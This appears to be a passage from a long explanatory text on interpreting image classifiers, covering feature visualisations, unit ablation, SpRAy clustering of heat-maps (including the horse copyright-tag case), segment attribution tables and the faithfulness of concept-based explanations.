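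The feather unit works because synthetic pictures and photographs take different routes through the network. Geirhos and colleagues wondered whether something similar happens in a network that nobody has tampered with. They studied the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one class, so we know what it should respond to.

They drew a picture for the "cat" unit, for example, and fed it back into the network. At each layer, they compared the activations it produced with those produced by photographs of cats. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

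In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity score was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic picture of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would be. It rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They reason that a good picture may differ from a photograph in colour and texture, but should activate the same units in the middle layers, where units respond to things like ears and paws. Their result is good evidence that the pictures are not typical examples of the network's usual input.

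But a picture can be useful to a person even if the network processes it in an unusual way. A cartoon of a cat looks very different from a photograph but can still show someone what to look for. The experiments with people show that synthetic pictures carry some information, although less than photographs. The comparison of routes covers only one network and one way of drawing the pictures. It gives a reason not to use such a picture as evidence of the steps the network takes to recognise a cat.

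The researchers recommend feature visualisations for exploration, not for confirming a hypothesis. Atrey and colleagues concluded the same about heat-maps of game-playing agents.

### From a unit to the whole network

Even an accurate picture of a unit describes only that unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, list three assumptions that such pictures encourage and that researchers often fail to check:

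- The picture is representative of the unit's behaviour.
- The unit is responsible for a clearly separate part of the task.
- The unit's behaviour is representative of the network's behaviour.

As a counterexample to the first assumption, they describe a unit that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. The best input for such a unit may be a plain grey square, because grey is the average of all possible noise patterns and so the most probable single image. Yet the images the unit normally responds to are full of black and white specks, so the grey square would mislead a reader about nearly all of them.

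The experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues test only this first assumption. Participants predicted a unit's activation, but not how that activation would affect the network's output. Someone could score 100% on this task and still be unable to predict whether the network will output "beagle".

Researchers usually test the second assumption by switching a unit off. One language network had a unit, well known as the "sentiment neuron", that responded to whether a text was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos cite a later study in which switching this unit off had little effect on the network's ability to judge sentiment. The name accurately described what the unit responded to, but the network could evidently do the task without it.

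The evidence on such units is mixed. Another study that Leavitt and Morcos cite found that switching off units that responded to particular features of language did more harm than switching off less specialised units. Switching off a unit also shows only how its loss affects a network that had learned to use it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore also trained image networks with a penalty that discouraged units from specialising in particular classes. These networks performed about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. This suggests that networks don't need units that respond to one class, though an ordinary network may still use the ones it has.

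Leavitt and Morcos propose a falsifiable prediction. If a network depends on units that respond to curves, switching one off should reduce accuracy on round objects, and more so if the unit responds more selectively to curves. They also consider that the network may instead represent curves by a combination of many units, in which case removing the combination should reduce accuracy more than removing any single unit.

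They also say visual inspection could be a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblots, because researchers can read their own beliefs into the pictures. This risk remains when researchers study groups of units.

### Readers notice the change they expect

In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), software draws a series of pictures for a group of units. Each series follows one direction in which the group's activations vary, and the reader has to say what changes from picture to picture. For example, stripes may become narrower, or the dark and light sides of an edge may swap places.

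Dey and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because people are more likely to notice a change they already expected. They published their interpretations so that others could check them. They did not measure how large the bias is.

The researchers first built a set of artificial filters that differed in the width and angle of their stripes and in the position of light and dark. One statistical method, independent component analysis, recovered all three properties, while another missed the angle and two more recovered none. This is a strong test because the researchers already knew the right answer.

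No such answer exists for the first two layers of InceptionV1. Dey and colleagues listed seven changes they expected, mainly from an earlier study in which people had sorted the units by eye, and then searched their pictures for them. The same method found all seven in both layers. But the people reading the pictures knew what they were looking for, and a series that showed something else could not have counted as a failure, so readers who had not seen the list would have provided a better test.

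They took about two minutes to interpret each series. At two minutes each, InceptionV1's 5,000 channels would take 167 hours. They expected the later layers to be harder, because nobody had a clear list of what to look for there.

### Can software take the reader's place?

Testing with people is also expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would need more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Their count of units is higher than Molnar's, presumably because it includes more of the network. They published their data partly so that others could build software to replace the participants. In their own first attempts, they tried to predict how easily people would understand a unit from how concentrated its activation was within an image and from how rarely it was active, but neither measure worked.

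Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an "interpretability index", which is the average similarity between the five images in a dataset that activate a unit most. The index is high if all five show striped fabric, and low if they show two cars, a cat and two plates of food. The researchers mainly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in another image network.

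Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against the answers people gave in the 2023 experiments. For each question, they used LPIPS to pick whichever of the two photographs was more similar to one of the unit's nine reference photographs, then compared these choices with the participants'. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50 and was weaker in the later layers.

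This makes the index a rough guide to early layers, where units respond to colours and textures. It is less useful in later layers, where units respond to objects and people most want to know what a unit does. Klindt and colleagues therefore used it on an early layer, but their network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, while the human answers were about a network trained on ImageNet. The check does not directly cover their use of the index.

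They found that certain combinations of units had a higher index than single units. As further support, they displayed the top images for some of the combinations and judged that these looked more coherent. This evidence again depends on a person looking at pictures. The index also does not show what the images have in common, so a reader would still have to choose a word for it.

Other software supplies a label for each unit. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes how this developed for artificial networks. Early systems matched units to a fixed list of concepts, and the next ones learned from descriptions written by people. More recent ones use networks such as CLIP, or large language models, to write the descriptions. Researchers have also used language models to describe units inside other language models and to score the descriptions.

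Lad and colleagues applied the idea to neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They worked with a "digital twin", a network trained to predict how the recorded neurons respond to images. Their method has four steps:

1. The twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million photographs, and the researchers keep the 15 with the strongest and the 15 with the weakest predicted response.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, writes a detailed caption for each photograph, then summarises what the captions have in common.
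3. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, draws new images from that summary.
4. The twin predicts how strongly the neuron would respond to the new images.

The study covered 438 neurons in V1, an early visual area, and 205 in V4, a later one. For more than 96% of neurons in both areas, the new images produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of natural images. Random photographs did this for only about 10% of neurons. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of neurons in V4 but only 56% in V1, perhaps because language has few words for the simple patterns that suppress V1 neurons.

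These success rates are high, and the method tests each description on new images, which a person reading feature visualisations rarely does. But the test uses the twin's predicted responses to those images, not recordings from the monkeys' neurons. It also does not measure simulatability, which requires that a person who reads the description can predict the neuron's response to a new photograph. That prediction depends on how the person understands the words. For example, "curved orange shapes" may make one reader think of a pumpkin and another think of a goldfish.

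A description can also pass such a test for the wrong reason. If a unit responds to red collars but all of its top photographs show beagles wearing them, the software may describe it as responding to beagles. If the image generator tends to draw beagles with red collars, its images would activate the unit and seem to confirm the description.

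## Can thousands of heat-maps be summarised without losing what matters?

Software can describe what the images that activate a unit most strongly have in common, and it can condense the heat-maps of a whole dataset so that a person reads a few groups or a short table instead of 50,000 maps. The simplest way to condense the maps is to average them, but this can hide most of what they show. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises ships. Its maps highlight the sails of some ships, the bow of others and the wheelhouse of still others. The average map highlights the middle of the picture and doesn't show which parts of a ship the network uses.

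### Grouping similar maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed sorting the maps into groups before anyone reads them. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), works on one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP map for every photograph in the class.
2. Bring the maps to the same size and, if necessary, the same scale. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the values in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid, so that each map became a list of 400 numbers. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
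3. Link each map to its k nearest neighbours, the maps whose numbers differ least from its own. They set k to the logarithm of the number of maps, which is about six for 500 maps.
4. Write the links as a matrix W, with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. Then compute the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links.
5. List the eigenvalues of L from the smallest upwards and look for a sudden jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of groups.
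6. Use the eigenvectors to sort the maps into that many groups, and show the groups to a person.

Steps 4 to 6 work because an eigenvector v of L assigns a number to each map, and its eigenvalue measures how much these numbers differ between linked maps:

eigenvalue = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² / Σ vᵢ²

The upper sum runs over all links and the lower one over all maps. If two groups have no links between them, all the maps within each group can share one number, and no link will join maps with different numbers. Each separate group therefore adds one eigenvalue of exactly zero.

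In an example with six maps, A to F, maps A, B and C are all linked to each other, and so are D, E and F. The table shows the eigenvalues with and without one extra link between C and D.

| Links between the two groups | Eigenvalues of L |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C to D | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |

Without the extra link, two eigenvalues are zero, one for each group. With it, only one is exactly zero, but the largest gap between eigenvalues still comes after the second. The eigenvector for the second eigenvalue, 0.44, is (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), and its signs separate A, B and C from D, E and F.

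Groups of real maps overlap more than this. When they overlap heavily, the eigenvalues rise smoothly, and the gap no longer shows how many groups there are. In their experiments, Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a rescaled version of L, which makes the eigenvalues comparable between classes of different sizes.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Their best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures edge patterns in small patches, summarises them statistically and passes the result to a linear classifier. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision (how well a classifier ranks photographs with a horse above the rest) of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

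The network's heat-maps highlighted the horse and rider, while many of the Fisher vector classifier's heat-maps highlighted a copyright tag at the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without anyone noticing the tags.

Editing the photographs confirmed this interpretation. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. It also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in test photographs with a tag than in those without one, whereas the tag made little difference to the network.

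This is partly because the classifier computes separate statistics for eight areas of the picture, so it can easily learn to use a mark that always appears in the same area.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups:

- a horse, usually with a rider
- the tag, in photographs in portrait format
- hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping
- the tag, in photographs in landscape format

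As a check, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the same analysis on the photographs and on the network's maps. Both times, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The tag groups therefore reflected what the Fisher vector classifier used, not just how the photographs looked.

But Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from reading individual maps, so the horse result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known cue. The aeroplane result is better evidence, because they had looked through the neural network's maps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with the aeroplane class. SpRAy then found large gaps between the eigenvalues for aeroplanes, and one group of maps highlighted the edges of the picture.

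The network accepted only square images, so software filled the space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. The filling around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output.

The hurdles show why it helps to look at maps as well as scores. Both classifiers found more of the horses when a photograph contained a hurdle, so the scores alone suggest that both relied on hurdles. But only the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the hurdles. The network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Photographs with hurdles tended to show the horse from the front in mid-jump, and this pose may have made the horses easier for the network to recognise. Removing the hurdles from the photographs would test this explanation directly.

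### One tag in two groups

The same tag formed two groups. Portrait and landscape photographs have different shapes, so shrinking their maps to the same square grid probably moved and stretched the tag differently. Hinns and Martens (2025) argue in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that this is a general weakness. SpRAy compares where maps are bright, so position tends to matter more than what the bright areas show.

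Three maps with four cells each are enough to see this.

| Bright region | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the left corner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tag in the right corner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Horse's head | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance between any two of these maps is √2 ≈ 1.41, so by this measure the two tags are no more alike than a tag and a horse's head. Maps for two different cues can also end up in one group if the cues lie in the same cell, as a beagle's face and its collar may.

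A cue is easier to miss when its position varies between images. Suppose 20 of 500 photographs have a tag in one corner, with five photographs for each corner. If each heat-map is linked to its six nearest neighbours, the map of a tagged photograph can link to only four others with the tag in the same corner. At least two of its links must go elsewhere, so the five maps cannot form a separate group. If all 20 tags were in the same corner, their 20 maps could form one.

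One way to separate cues that overlap in the picture is to compute the scores at a layer inside the network, where different channels may respond to different cues. Delzer and Bender did this in a 2026 study and found that the choice of layer affected the result more than any other setting. However, scores from a deep layer don't form a readable picture, so someone has to go back to the photographs in each group and guess what they have in common.

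A person also has to look at each group of maps and name what they highlight, such as "hurdles". Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises the classifier's strategies without any human interaction, but only the sorting is automatic. If the bright patch covers both a beagle's face and its collar, a group of 100 such maps is as ambiguous as one.

Grouping the maps still saves a lot of time. If each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had four groups and a person read five maps from each group, that would be 20,000 maps, or about 56 hours at ten seconds per map. A dataset with the same classes and a million photographs would take no longer if the number of groups stayed the same.

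### What happens when the cue is subtle or rare?

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on datasets in which they knew which images had the misleading cue. Each dataset had two classes:

- Squares contains artificial images. The network has to say whether a small red square is dark or bright, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling contains celebrities' faces, smiling or not. The cue is how opaque a watermark in the corner is.
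- CelebA Blond contains faces with blond or other hair, and the cue is gender.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue. The cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and the cue is their size.

Each of the first four datasets had two versions of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, each class had 490 images with the usual value of the cue and 10 with the opposite value. For example, most smiling faces had a bold watermark and 10 had a faint one. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values and the other was split 490 to 10. Follicles was left unchanged and had larger minority groups.

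The table shows how well SpRAy identified the minority groups. Two figures in a cell refer to the two classes.

| Dataset and version | Images SpRAy put in the minority group | Share that belonged there (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 11 | 100 and 82 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 100 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 30 and 12 | 20 and 58 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | No usable groups | – |
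| CelebA Blond, both versions | No usable groups | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 11, in one class only | 73 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 11 | 82 |
| Follicles | 92 and 145 | 76 and 63 |

The groups were consistently accurate only for the simplest dataset. In the worst case, SpRAy put 30 non-smiling faces in the group meant for images with a bold watermark, but only six of them had one. Someone looking through that group would be unlikely to notice the watermark.

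SpRAy also had limited success on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where the healthy tissue came equally from the two hospitals, so small numbers were not the problem. The colour cast is often faint, and only 71% and 65% of the images in SpRAy's two groups were correctly placed, which is only moderately better than an arbitrary split.

These figures are also better than the software would achieve alone. Four standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots of the maps. They knew which cue they were looking for and tried many settings. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would find the same groups.

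Delzer and Bender were looking for groups based on the hospital in Camelyon17 and gender in CelebA Blond, but SpRAy sometimes grouped images by other cues. One Camelyon17 group contained images partly covered by a black bar, and the CelebA Blond faces were often grouped by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they weren't the cues they were looking for, though an auditor might see them as discoveries. The black bar appeared only on healthy tissue, so the network could have learned to use it, although nobody tested whether it did.

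Poor groups can make a network worse if engineers use them to repair it, because some repair methods need to know which images contain the cue. One such method penalises the network for responding to the cue. On Follicles, it raised the average accuracy across the four combinations of class and cue from 72.5% to 79.8% when it used the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% when it used labels from SpRAy. On the symmetric version of Squares, the same method reached 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true ones, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical. Chance evidently plays a large part in these comparisons.

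The study tested SpRAy on a much harder problem than the horse photographs. The copyright tag was either present or absent, and it appeared on a fifth of the horse pictures. In CelebA Smiling, every face had a watermark that varied only in opacity, and the minority was 2% of each class. The results therefore don't contradict the 2019 findings, but a strategy that a network follows on only 0.5% of images would be even rarer than that minority.

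### Tables of named segments

Hinns and Martens avoid the problem of position by giving each region a name before they summarise the maps. Segmentation software outlines parts of each photograph, such as the eyes, the mane or a watermark. For each segment, they compute the average value of the heat-map:

segment average = sum of the map's values in the segment / number of pixels in the segment

A Segment Attribution Table lists the results without their signs, with one row per segment. Combining the tables for many photographs by segment name puts watermarks from all four corners in the same row.

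Photographs don't all contain the same segments, so there are two ways to average a segment's values across them. The relative average covers only the photographs in which the software found the segment. The absolute average covers all the photographs and counts a missing segment as zero. The table shows both averages for four photographs of zebras, using invented values.

| Segment | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Relative average | Absolute average |
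|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.012 | – | – | – | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Eyes | 0.008 | 0.010 | – | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Mane | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The watermark ranks first by relative average and last by absolute average. The relative average is better for finding a rare cue, but it does not show that the cue is rare, so Hinns and Martens print the number of photographs next to each name.

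To test the method, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra pictures. The share of zebra pictures with a watermark varied from network to network. Once that share reached about 15%, the watermark ranked clearly among the most important of 12 segments. Accuracy on pictures with and without watermarks stayed similar until the share passed 25%, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have noticed the problem later.

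However, Hinns and Martens computed these tables from test pictures that all had the watermark, and varied how common it was only in the training data. The experiment shows that the tables can reveal a weak reliance on a cue, but not that they can reveal a cue present in only 0.5% of the maps.

The method's main assumption is the choice of names. For most of the experiments on animals, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for 12 typical parts of each class and edited the list. For the watermark test, they replaced "neck" with "watermark", so they had already given the software the cue to look for. The software can also choose segments by itself, but then it may miss a small tag, mislabel it or outline a whole dog instead of its parts.

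Segmentation also affects the ranking. When segments are ranked by their absolute average, one that the software often misses ranks low however much the network relies on it. Six attribution methods largely agreed on which parts of a chihuahua mattered, but Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading because all six rankings depend on the same segments.

Averaging within a segment loses information too. If half of a segment raises the score and the other half lowers it, the two can cancel out. Large, faint areas also rank low. Suppose the eyes cover 200 pixels with an average of 0.01, and the grass covers 10,000 pixels with an average of 0.001. The eyes rank first, even though their total is 2 and the grass's total is 10. The tables also record the totals, so a reader can check for this.

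Comparing two networks is often more informative than reading one table. Hinns and Martens trained one network on photographs of actions in typical surroundings, such as climbing on a rock wall or fishing on water, and a second on more varied photographs. For all three actions they compared, the person ranked higher in the second network's table than in the first's, but came first in only one of the six tables, so the second network probably still relied heavily on the background.

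ExSum measures the coverage, validity and sharpness of rules about words. The segments make similar rules possible for photographs, because they divide a picture into parts that a rule can refer to. Someone could write the rule "in zebra pictures, the eyes have a higher average than the mane" and count how often it holds. Like ExSum's rules, it would describe the heat-maps and not the network's output.

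### Summaries by concept

A network may respond to features such as stripes or blur, which have no clear outline for software to segment. Concept-based methods look for these features in the network's internal activity. Delzer and Bender describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, and images that don't. They record the network's activations for both sets at one layer and train a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's weights form a vector v that points from "no stripes" towards "stripes".

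The effect of the concept on a class score f for one photograph is then

S = ∇f · v

where the gradient is taken with respect to the activations at that layer. A positive S means that a small shift towards "stripes" would raise the score. Repeating this for every photograph of a zebra and counting the positive values summarises the class in a single number, which doesn't depend on where the stripes are in the picture.

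The result depends on the probe dataset, the labelled images that define the concepts. If every collar in it is on a dog, the vector for "collar" will partly point towards "dog". Different probe datasets can lead to very different explanations of the same network, and an explanation based on one may not hold for images from another.

The concepts can also be harder for a network to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. If a network recognises beagles reliably but can barely tell whether a dog is wearing a collar, it is unlikely to recognise beagles by first detecting the collar, even if beagles in the data often wear collars. Concepts that stand out in the images are safer to use.

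The third limit is how many concepts a reader can use. Existing methods use hundreds or even thousands, but in human studies the explanations became much less useful beyond 32. A shorter list is easier to use, but someone has to choose what to leave out. If nobody has thought of copyright tags, a list of 32 concepts for horses will include manes, saddles and hurdles but not the tags.

### Do discovered concepts match the network's calculation?

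Newer methods find concepts without a list, for example by grouping parts of images that produce similar activity in the network. A person then names each group. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) tested how faithful seven such methods are.

They reasoned that someone should be able to get from a faithful explanation to the network's output. The calculation has to be simple, because the reader is supposed to do something like it mentally. They therefore used a weighted sum:

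estimated score for class i = Σ αᵢₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is how strongly concept k is present in the image, and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance for class i according to the explanation. The scores are converted to probabilities in the usual way. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and real probabilities, and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1.

Suppose an image has a strength of 3 for "stripes" and 2 for "mane". The importances of "stripes" and "mane" are 2 and 1 for the class "zebra", and 0 and 2 for "horse". The estimated scores are then 8 for "zebra" and 4 for "horse", which give "zebra" a probability of 98%. If the network's real scores are 8 and 7, its probability for "zebra" is only 73%. The explanation leads to the right class, but its error is 0.25, so a reader would wrongly think the network was almost certain.

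Kumar and Ahuja checked their measure in a way similar to the tests with random weights. When they used the weights of the network's last layer as the explanation, the error was 0. It rose to 0.862 with random importances, and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An earlier measure gave explanations with random importances a perfect score because it did not use the importances.

The table shows results for a network that classifies photographs of objects. Each method could use five concepts per class. The last column shows how often the class with the highest estimated score matched the network's prediction.

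| Method | Error | Same class as the network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 |
| Random concepts and importances | 0.883 | 1.3 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. The best one trains a second network to rewrite the first network's activity as a small number of active features, and even it put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Three methods had errors about as large as those of random explanations, or larger.

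The last column looks much better, but estimating the right class 99% of the time doesn't show that an explanation correctly identifies which concepts matter, because random importances still gave 97.5%. The 99% might satisfy a reader who only wants to know which class the network will choose. An auditor who wants to know what would happen without the copyright tag needs the importances to be right.

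Using more concepts did not reliably help. Four of the methods improved slightly or got worse, and only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. Part of the accuracy of those two methods, and of ICE, also comes from a remainder that matches no concept and could not be shown to a person in a readable form.

The study covers only the last layer of each network, where a weighted sum exactly describes what the network does. It doesn't measure whether people understand the concepts. It also judges every method by a calculation that some of the methods' developers never intended. ICE, for instance, was designed to reconstruct the network's internal activity and then pass the result through the rest of the network. That may be a fair way to judge whether its concepts preserve information, but no reader could do it in their head.

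### Can someone predict the output from a summary?

Kumar and Ahuja's calculation resembles a forward test with an ideal reader, who knows the exact strength of every concept in a new image and makes no arithmetic mistakes. A real person has to judge by eye whether an image has "a lot of stripes", so someone who followed the explanation literally would probably do worse than the table suggests, although people can also draw on what they have learned from examples.

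A summary can help people predict some of a classifier's results. Someone who knows about the tag groups could predict that the horse classifier will report a horse in a picture of a tagged sports car, which nobody would expect from its average precision. But the groups don't show how much a tag counts against other evidence, so the reader would have to guess whether the classifier would report a horse in a tagged photograph of a boat on open water.

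Researchers could measure how much a summary helps by repeating Hase and Bansal's forward test with summaries instead of explanations of single inputs. Comparing several summaries of several networks this way would take thousands of answers.

Language models could give those answers cheaply, but their answers would first have to match people's on a shared set of questions. A match on short summaries would not be enough, because a language model can take in a list of 500 concepts at once and might do best with a summary far too long for a person to use.
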